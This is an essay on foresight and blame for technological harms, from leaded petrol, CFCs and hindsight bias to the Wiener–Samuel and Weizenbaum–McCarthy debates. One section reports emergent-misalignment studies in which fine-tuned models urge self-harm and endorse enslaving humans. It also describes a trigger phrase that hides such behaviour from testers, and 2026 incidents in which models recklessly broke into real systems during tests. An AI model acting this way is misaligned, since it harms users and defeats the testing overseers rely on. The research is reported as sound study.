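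McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 per person. They took children's blood-lead levels from national health surveys that began in 1976, and inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol the country had burned. They then applied the relation between blood lead and IQ found in earlier studies of children. The estimate is rough because the early levels are reconstructions and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. The critics of 1925 did not describe this loss of intelligence. They expected lead poisoning to spread unnoticed, but did not know that amounts too small to make a child ill could lower intelligence. Still, they were right about the kind of harm and its slow, hidden course, which was reason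 enough to insist on independent tests before sale.

### A gas that seemed safe

Household refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and leaks of methyl chloride, which has little smell, killed people in their homes. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire and wanted a substitute. In 1928 Midgley and the chemists Albert Henne and Robert McNary made dichlorodifluoromethane, the first of the gases sold as Freon. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful and breathed it out over a candle flame, which went out. This was showmanship, like the hand-washing, but it was honest, because the gas does not burn and is barely toxic. Fire and poison were the dangers that people then knew to look for in a refrigerant.

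Scientists had to learn that the gases were building up before they could see the real danger. In the late 1950s, the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector that could pick out such gases at a few parts per trillion. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972, he found one of the CFCs in the air all along the route. His figures implied that most of the CFC ever made was still in the atmosphere. Yet when he and two colleagues published the measurements in 1973, they wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

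Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. Rain does not wash them out and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over decades they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split the molecules, which releases chlorine atoms (Cl). These attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

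Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a loose oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone and frees the chlorine to react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published this in June 1974. The physicist Sydney Chapman was publishing the first theory of how sunlight makes ozone in 1930, when Midgley blew out his candle, and that theory did not include chlorine.

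The harm from CFCs was unforeseeable in 1930 and for about forty years afterwards. Lovelock knew where the gas had gone and still saw no danger, though he was far better placed to see one than Midgley had been. So even if anybody who releases an almost indestructible gas ought to ask where it goes, the answer was not enough to reveal the harm.

Governments then acted faster than they had on lead, although producers again asked for proof. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production before researchers had settled what was causing the Antarctic loss. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. The treaty came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, whereas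 fifty years passed between Clark's letter and the EPA's proposal. This comparison slightly overstates how well the regulators of CFCs did, because spray cans had cheap substitutes.

Officials who received Clark's letter had a specific warning but lacked independent tests and the legal power to act on the results. Nobody had given such a warning about CFCs. Lovelock's habit of measuring things that nobody had asked about helped, and so did governments' willingness to act on a theory. Midgley deserves no blame for the damage to the ozone layer, but companies that went on selling CFCs after 1974 could not claim that the danger was still unknown, as it had been in 1930.

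### The Collingridge dilemma

People can easily change a technology only while they do not know its effects. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). CFCs fit this description well, since a whole industry depended on them by the time anyone knew what they did.

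Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) reports his argument that people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but could not have anticipated later problems such as air pollution and lead in petrol. The point about lead is true for 1908, but only because Midgley's additive was still more than a decade away. The decisions about leaded petrol came between 1922 and 1925, when the danger was known and the technology could still be controlled. Clark, Henderson and Hamilton had described the danger, and stopping was still easy enough for production to halt for more than nine months. Lead in petrol is therefore a poor example of the dilemma, unless one treats it as a late effect of the car rather than as a technology with its own early stage.

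Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern with the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, as Kehoe did when his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that Collingridge stressed the order of events, and argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than that. The history of lead supports this. Decades of sales did not by themselves produce knowledge, because the industry with the most to lose was paying for the research.

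Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he advised makers to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some prediction. If people in 1908 could not foresee polluted air, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. He would settle for keeping some easily corrected options among those under development.

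The history of CFCs gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A chemist in 1930 could have seen, without knowing anything about ozone, that nobody can take back a gas that stays in the air for decades. But the same stability kept the gas from burning or poisoning anyone. Without a prediction of a specific harm, a manufacturer had no good reason to go back to a refrigerant that could kill people in their sleep.

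### Judging foresight afterwards

Everyone who now judges Midgley knows how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003) measured how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of these four groups, the outcome presented was false.

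In one sample, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also judged the evidence differently. Those who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

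In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants, which found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all comparisons. The atlas also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its title and wording are so close to those of the Brazilian study that it may report the same data. An earlier review, also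 called *Hindsight Bias* (2012), counted more than 800 papers on the subject and cited evidence from fields including labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The bias is therefore probably real, though its size evidently varies.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge whether somebody took reasonable precautions, a question closer to Midgley's case. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under a formula that American courts often use, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The city should therefore hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

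One group decided in advance, at a mock planning hearing, and 24% (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. A second group heard a mock trial in which the city had not hired anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference, with 56.0% (14 of 25) holding the city liable. The groups were small, the students decided alone rather than as juries, and people are more likely to assign blame at a trial than at a planning hearing, but a gap of more than thirty points is still hard to dismiss.

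Some of the shift could be reasonable, since an outcome may be evidence of how likely it was, as *Hindsight Evidence* argues. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages to 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the higher figure is right. After such a flood, the juror should give that figure a 75% chance, which raises the average to 12.5%, above the threshold for hiring an operator. However, the students were instructed to judge the city by what it knew when it decided, and it did not know then that a flood would happen.

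Anyone who now calls a harm "obvious" is in the same position as those mock jurors, and the failure of the judge's warning suggests that resolving to be fair is not enough. It helps more to look for predictions people made before the harm and ask what grounds they gave and how informed opponents answered. Even this search can mislead, because a historian who knows that leaded petrol poisoned people will notice Clark's letter and may overlook equally worried letters about dangers that never came.

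The case against leaded petrol holds up fairly well under this check. Its critics reasoned from established facts about lead, and Midgley admitted that he had no data. But the danger was not obvious in 1925. Most of the public health experts did not favour a ban, and Frederick Flinn, who studied the additive for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote privately that the more he worked with it, the less sure he was whether it was a real public hazard. He was still convinced there was some hazard, and wanted "unprejudiced persons" to study it. The companies had good reason to want such a study too, but they obtained a veto over the government's research instead. They deserve blame for that, even if nobody in 1925 could have been sure what honest tests would find.

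## Wiener and Samuel, 1960: does a machine do only what its makers put in?

Unlike a chemical such as tetraethyl lead, a machine that learns changes as it runs, and it may do things its maker never considered. In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal Science about whether this takes the machine out of its maker's control. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could.

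In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this that they could always step in and correct a machine. Wiener replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and his main evidence was IBM's checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with tactics that might be unforeseen.

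Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he thought they might do so too late. A driver who reacts slowly hits the wall before braking, and a fast machine may likewise finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing. An off switch does not help people who don't know when to use it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall because they cannot feel where their limbs are. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that people understand the technology seconds too late rather than decades.

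Wiener also worried about badly stated goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

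Samuel replied in September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are ones the programmer specified in advance, or follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

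Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about learning, and less about badly stated goals than this exchange suggests. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes a 1949 draft for the New York Times in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people ask, rather than what people ought to ask. In the bottle factory example, too, the machine does exactly what its owner asked.

### How the checkers program learned

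Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had described his program in July 1959, five months before Wiener gave the lecture that became his article. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each *x* measured a feature of the position, such as how freely one side's pieces could move compared with the other's, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions to choose a move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program.

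Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with their scores. A stored score might come from a search three moves deep, so when the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played very good openings but was still only a better-than-average novice.

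The other method, which Samuel called generalisation, changed the weights. After each move the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and replaced those that proved least useful.

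For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Three losses by Alpha counted as a sign that its adjustments were going wrong, and the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

Over the first 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to "better-than-average". At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted against itself what it had earlier counted in its favour. It soon played the middle game well but never learned conventional openings.

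Samuel set the program's goal himself instead of having the program learn it. He fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and noted that reversing its sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and keep improving at it. The fixed rule also closed a loophole he had found. The program adjusted its scores to agree with later scores, so without the rule it could have achieved perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes.

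Samuel put in the rules of checkers, the goal, a list of features and a procedure for adjusting weights. He could not put in the weights themselves because, as his summary said, the correct ones were unknown. He even doubted that anybody knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper list of features.

### Causes and predictions

When Samuel says that nothing comes out which has not been put in, he may mean only that every output has a cause in the program, the data and the opponent's moves. That is true of the checkers program, and Wiener never denied it. But the statement is reassuring only if it also means that the programmer can predict the output, which does not follow from the output having a cause. Anyone can tell a computer to multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each without knowing what the product will be.

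Wiener made roughly this distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in 1963. He allowed that the designer had "in one sense" built in the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble beating his own program, yet for a considerable time it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some instruction and practice.

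The argument skips a step, because a player may know an opponent's habits and still lose by calculating less well. Samuel gave Fortune magazine an explanation of this sort. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his view that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, without using any technique unknown to people. In a few seconds it did an analysis that would take a person years. But this explanation supports Wiener's point about time, since a maker who needs years to check a move cannot predict it during the game.

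Samuel's exception for malfunctions also leaves out programming errors. In his second series of games, one such error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for part of the time. The computer had not broken down, and it ran the program exactly as written. Samuel or an assistant had put the error in without meaning to, which can happen even with a machine that learns nothing.

A person can believe that a machine is entirely mechanical and has no will, that humans do have one, and that the machine will still surprise its maker. So no one has to choose between believing in magic and denying human will. Some of Samuel's colleagues would have been content to give up the special status of human will. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other early AI researchers, told Fortune that people are no more or less determinate than computers.

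A programmer may also be responsible for an output without having predicted it. People who keep a large dog are responsible for a bite they did not expect, partly because they know that dogs sometimes bite. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are its programmer's makes it harder for the programmer to avoid responsibility. Like the value-neutrality thesis, the claim treats the machine as having no purposes of its own, but it attributes the purposes to the maker, whereas defenders of neutrality usually attribute them to the user.

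Wiener thought that because learning machines will surprise us, we should take more care before starting them, especially where nobody could stop them in time. But his position could become an excuse more easily than Samuel's. If learning machines do things that nobody can foresee, a maker might say that nobody is to blame for them.

### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel kept this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He argued that people would stay in charge because showing machines how to do this would require still greater understanding.

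Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. Some researchers were already building networks of simple connected units that strengthened their connections after successful responses. In his 1959 paper, Samuel had written that this approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use. By 1964 he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

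Today's language models come from the network approach that Samuel set aside. Developers have built them without the understanding he thought they would need, though the models are not copies of the brain. The checkers program had a list of features that anyone could read to see which ones counted most, but developers don't write such a list for a language model.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on the dispute while commenting on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. He praised the paper as level-headed. In it, Wiener had said that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to Samuel's own view. According to Samuel, Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought these fears had proved largely unjustified, and found it ironic that Wiener, who died in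 1964, had not lived to see this.

Samuel had good reason to say that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. But in the same comments he said that they had mainly been used to store and process information. Those uses did not test Wiener's warning, which concerned machines that learn, act quickly and are hard to stop. Samuel also excused Wiener for underestimating computers in 1952, because nobody could have foreseen how fast and cheap they would become. If so, Samuel may have had little basis in 1981 for confidence about the machines of the next forty years.

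### A model trained on bad code

A 2025 experiment tests Samuel's claim on a modern system. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues *fine-tuned* finished language models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples contained a request for help with computer code and an answer with an undisclosed security hole. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code.

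Some of the answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or hostile to people in ways the model's developer had tried to prevent. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, the models encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans and made extremely sexist remarks. The effect was especially strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time after fine-tuning and essentially never before it. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment* because it spread far beyond the narrow task in the examples.

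Comparison models helped to show the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause the problem. More surprisingly, a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. The code had the same holes, but the assistant was now helping the user instead of silently exposing them to attack. The models seem to have learned something general from that difference.

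The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. On another set, which the researchers had fixed before running the test, the rate for GPT-4o trained on the insecure code was 5.7%. A critic has pointed out that a jailbroken GPT-4o, one trained to comply with harmful requests, reached 5.2% on that set. On those questions, the insecure code did little more damage than jailbreak training, a known way to corrupt a model. The difference from the class version still needs explaining, since both used the same code.

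Later experiments found the effect in other models, sometimes at higher rates. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that it was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. It also appeared in models not yet trained on human judgements, so such training cannot be its only source. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice instead of code raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

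In the same study, the researchers tried to repair the model by *steering*, which means adjusting its internal activity while it writes an answer. They pushed that activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Two versions of the method raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, well above the 56.3% it had scored before the bad advice. But they removed only about half of its misaligned answers, cutting the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

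### Did anyone expect it?

In hindsight, it may seem obvious that bad training makes a bad model. *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces a social media exchange in which one commentator argued this. He wrote that the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users in one area, so it was fairly straightforward that the harm would spread. This is a version of Samuel's argument, because it traces the bad answers to something bad that the researchers put in.

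Evans answered that researchers his team surveyed before publication had not expected the results. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that "a little survey" had asked people to predict the outcome without telling them what the team had found. He also knew of no earlier theory that predicted this kind of spread. The survey was small, but people made their predictions before they learned the results, so it is better evidence than anyone's later feeling of having known all along. Fischhoff's students, after all, could not set aside an outcome they had read even when he asked them to.

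The commentator was right about causes, because the models would not have changed without the insecure code or something like it. But nobody had put remarks about enslaving humans into the 6,000 examples. Such ideas came from the enormous body of text on which developers had first trained the models. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the models as having grouped insecure code with other harmful material such as Nazism and murder. Evans suspects that the fine-tuning rewarded malicious behaviour in one area while nothing pushed the models to stay well behaved elsewhere.

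A harm that researchers did not foresee in 2024 may still be foreseeable now. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples damages its behavior unevenly, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict this unevenness from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples today therefore has good reason to expect trouble, and can get some idea of which questions will draw the worst answers.

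Testing the finished model will catch many such faults, but not all. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

### Preferences without a will

In these experiments, people deliberately trained the models on harmful examples. In mid-2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Meta and Google confirmed similar events. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt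 at concealment.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will still holds up fairly well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defends that part of his case today, holding that AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. It argues that because a model has no need to keep itself alive, it also lacks the motives for self-preservation and dominance that stories of machine takeover assume. Emergent misalignment is compatible with this view, since a model that turns hostile after training on a few thousand examples of bad code does not appear to have had a firm will of its own beforehand.

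But the same essay undermines Samuel's claim that the machine's intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance". It argues that nobody could write human values into a program explicitly, because they are too numerous, they conflict, and people are unaware of many of them. Models instead learn them from text people have written. A developer who trains a model this way puts in many preferences without choosing each one or even knowing what they are. The text also contains a good deal of cruelty, and a model can learn from that too.

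Part of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of words. The essay defines values as "systematic preferences", and by that definition a model that reliably prefers some answers to others does have values, although it got them from people. The essay's defence of Samuel then depends on the word "own", and on the claim that a system without needs cannot have goals of its own. That may be true, but such a system can still do harm. A task and too little caution are enough to explain the break-ins in the 2026 incidents, much as in Wiener's war game, without supposing that the models wanted power.

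The essay also says that a model's goals come from the user's request. That fits many ordinary cases, but not when a fine-tuned model answers a harmless question by recommending the enslavement of humanity. The user did not ask for that answer, and the people who trained the model did not specify it. Samuel's account does not cover it, since he allowed only for the programmer's intentions and whatever followed from them by the programmer's rules. One could stretch "followed from" to include anything training produces, but then the claim is again only about causes.

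### Who answers for behaviour nobody chose

If Samuel's strongest point is right and a machine has no will, it cannot deserve blame, so people cannot shift responsibility onto it. A user who asked an innocent question has done nothing wrong either. That leaves the people who built, trained and deployed the system. They helped cause the behaviour and were free to act otherwise, so whether they deserve blame depends mainly on what they knew or could have known.

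Suppose a company had fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024, and the model had then told a customer to harm himself. The company could fairly say that researchers did not expect this, a defence it would no longer have in 2026. Even in 2024 the defence would be weak if the company had released the model without asking it any questions outside programming, because a few hundred would probably have revealed the fault. A company that had tested carefully would have a much better excuse if a hidden phrase triggered the behaviour.

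Responsibility may also be divided. The company that fine-tunes a model has often bought access to it from another developer, which chose the original training text and knows more about how the model reacts to further training. The company knows what is in its own fine-tuning examples. Each could have prevented the harm with information that the other had, so the developer should warn its customers about emergent misalignment and the customers should check their data.

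Makers can prepare for surprises without predicting each one, and Samuel did so rather well. He regularly switched off the learning and compared the program's choices with those of checkers masters, and he could restore earlier settings by hand if the learning went wrong. A bad strategy would also lose only a game of checkers. Wiener worried about what would happen when people gave learning machines more important work without such checks.

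The 2026 incidents should be judged in the same way. Nobody at Anthropic chose the break-ins, but people had decided to test the models' ability to attack computers, and a configuration mistake had left the supposed simulations connected to the internet. A developer running such tests may be unable to predict which outside system a model will enter, but it can foresee that a model might enter one, and it is responsible for checking for an internet connection before the test begins.

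## Weizenbaum and McCarthy, 1976: speech recognition and machine psychotherapy

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether a machine could surprise its maker. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by following simple rules. The program did only what he had told it to do, but its users' reactions surprised him and helped persuade him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he argued that computers should not do some kinds of work even if they can do it well. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, attacked the book in a review. Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy had misread and misquoted him.

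### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with rules for turning a sentence containing one of them into a reply. With its best-known script, DOCTOR, it imitated Carl Rogers's style of therapy, in which the therapist often repeats a patient's remark as a question.

Suppose a user types "My brother never calls me." ELIZA finds "brother", which its script lists as a family word, and replies "Tell me more about your family." It also changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and stores the result. If the user then types "I am unhappy", the program matches the pattern "I am" followed by anything, and puts the rest into a ready-made question, "How long have you been unhappy?" If the next remark is "It rained all week", which contains no keyword, ELIZA can reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or use the stored sentence to reply "Earlier you said your brother never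 calls you." The last reply seems attentive, but nothing in the program represents what a brother is.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing without arousing suspicion. He explained in an interview that if a psychiatrist asks a patient to talk about San Francisco's fishing fleet, nobody wonders why such an educated man hasn't heard of it. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not a chatbot. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed experiments that he never ran, such as making the program gradually worse to find out when people stopped believing in a human partner.

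A reviewer in *Cryptolog* (1977), an internal magazine of the US National Security Agency, listed three reactions to ELIZA that had alarmed Weizenbaum. Practising psychiatrists hailed it as a breakthrough in automated therapy. People of all levels of education became emotionally involved with it, and some asked him to leave the room so they could talk to it in private. Many believed it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language.

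Weizenbaum had partly foreseen this. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. But he expected the effect to wear off, and wrote in 1966 that once someone explains a program plainly, "its magic crumbles away". His own secretary was one of the people who asked for privacy, even though she had seen him build the program, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*.

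### Work that computers should not do

Weizenbaum's book is long and digressive, and the clearest statement of its argument comes from a critic. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
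3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

Weizenbaum also argued, more cautiously, that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This objection would no longer hold if somebody built a wise computer, but the argument about whole persons would still apply, because it concerns what happens to people who confide in a machine, however well it performs.

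Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce two kinds of project. He found the first kind repugnant in itself, including work that amounted to "an attack on life itself" and work that put a computer in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", such as machine psychotherapy. The second kind, for which his main example was speech recognition, had irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He thought researchers should avoid such projects, or at least think very carefully before starting one, and should pursue one only if it met a pressing human need that was hard to meet in any other way.

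Under these rules, responsibility begins much earlier than it does under the claim that users alone are responsible. Weizenbaum thought a therapy program would do harm even if nobody misused it and it comforted a patient exactly as its designer intended. He also treated ignorance of the consequences as a reason to stop, whereas defenders of makers usually treat it as an excuse.

Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the rules would forbid far too much, because almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport has side effects that nobody can foresee. He also thought that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes desirable, as when officials count anonymous votes. Hayhurst had made much the same objection to Henderson's demand that companies prove a substance harmless before selling it. Weizenbaum's condition about pressing needs narrows his rule,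 but somebody still has to judge which needs are pressing. A researcher in 1976 could also easily underestimate what people would do with a technology that did not yet exist.

Buchanan was more troubled by Weizenbaum's reluctance to give reasons. In a passage about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, Weizenbaum suggested that the duty to protect life was reason enough to stop, and asked "Why does it have to be explained?" Buchanan replied that voters and legislators cannot make informed decisions if scientists don't explain theirs. He was also not reassured by Weizenbaum's advice that each scientist should obey an inner voice, because other people cannot know what it says. This is a strong objection. People can still check whether Henderson and Hamilton had good grounds for opposing leaded petrol because they gave their reasons.

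### The review and the reply

Much of McCarthy's review was about motives. According to Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), McCarthy repeatedly traced the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned readers that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum compared the political charge to the earlier habit of calling opponents "pinko" or "commie", and called the charge about MIT absurd and indecent.

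McCarthy also listed what he took to be the book's five main points, one of which was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied by quoting page 210 of the book, where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued instead that a computer's intelligence must remain alien in some human affairs, because computers learn about the world through different experiences from people's.

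Weizenbaum accepted the second point, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. The third point McCarthy listed was that science has led people to a wrong view of life. Weizenbaum replied that science impoverishes people's view of life only when they take it to be the sole legitimate perspective, and that religion or a political dogma would do the same if treated the same way.

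McCarthy also attributed to Weizenbaum the view that science is not the only, or even the main, source of knowledge. Weizenbaum defended this view by asking whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were biologically his. Genetic tests can now establish this, which weakens the example, but most parents still believe it without a test.

The fifth point was that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum said he would call very few people bad, and named Hitler and Himmler. He considered some AI researchers' views dangerous but wanted people to discuss them, not suppress them. He did call the US Defense Department "on the whole bad".

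McCarthy also accused Weizenbaum of holding that researchers should give up on a problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum pointed to page 198 of his book, where he had written that present ignorance does not justify arguments about what computers can never do. His page references are a good defense against these specific charges. But the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg also read the book as making a stronger claim than Weizenbaum admitted to. He thought it prophesied that machines would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree.

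Weizenbaum himself faced an accusation over an internal memorandum he had quoted without naming its author. He said the author had allowed this on condition of anonymity. McCarthy's computer file of the reply ends with a message to Edward Fredkin, an MIT computer scientist who evidently wrote the memorandum. McCarthy recalled Fredkin saying that Weizenbaum had simply announced that he would quote it, and asked what Fredkin remembered, but the file contains no answer.

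Other reviewers were milder. Benjamin Kuipers, a doctoral student at MIT, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with shrill attacks on AI researchers. Buchanan called it worth discussing despite its "backbiting". In an email of September 1976, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he found Buchanan's review deep and not at all offensive, and that he would therefore think carefully before answering it. He added that his reply to McCarthy's review still stood, because McCarthy seemed unwilling to change the review.

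Lederberg's first version, which he emailed to McCarthy in March (Lederberg, 1976, *Weizenbaum book*), does not discuss machine therapy. His revised version does, and Weizenbaum believed his own comments had prompted some of the changes. Lederberg accepted that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of being human, which is close to Weizenbaum's second step. But he objected to declaring the brain beyond understanding. Biologists had once thought that the core of a cell's ability to reproduce could not be understood in chemical terms, and he blamed that belief for long delays in working out the structure of DNA.

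### Who would use speech recognition

In the book, Weizenbaum objected to speech recognition on three grounds, according to *And finally …*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews. The system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and governments might use listening machines to monitor telephones.

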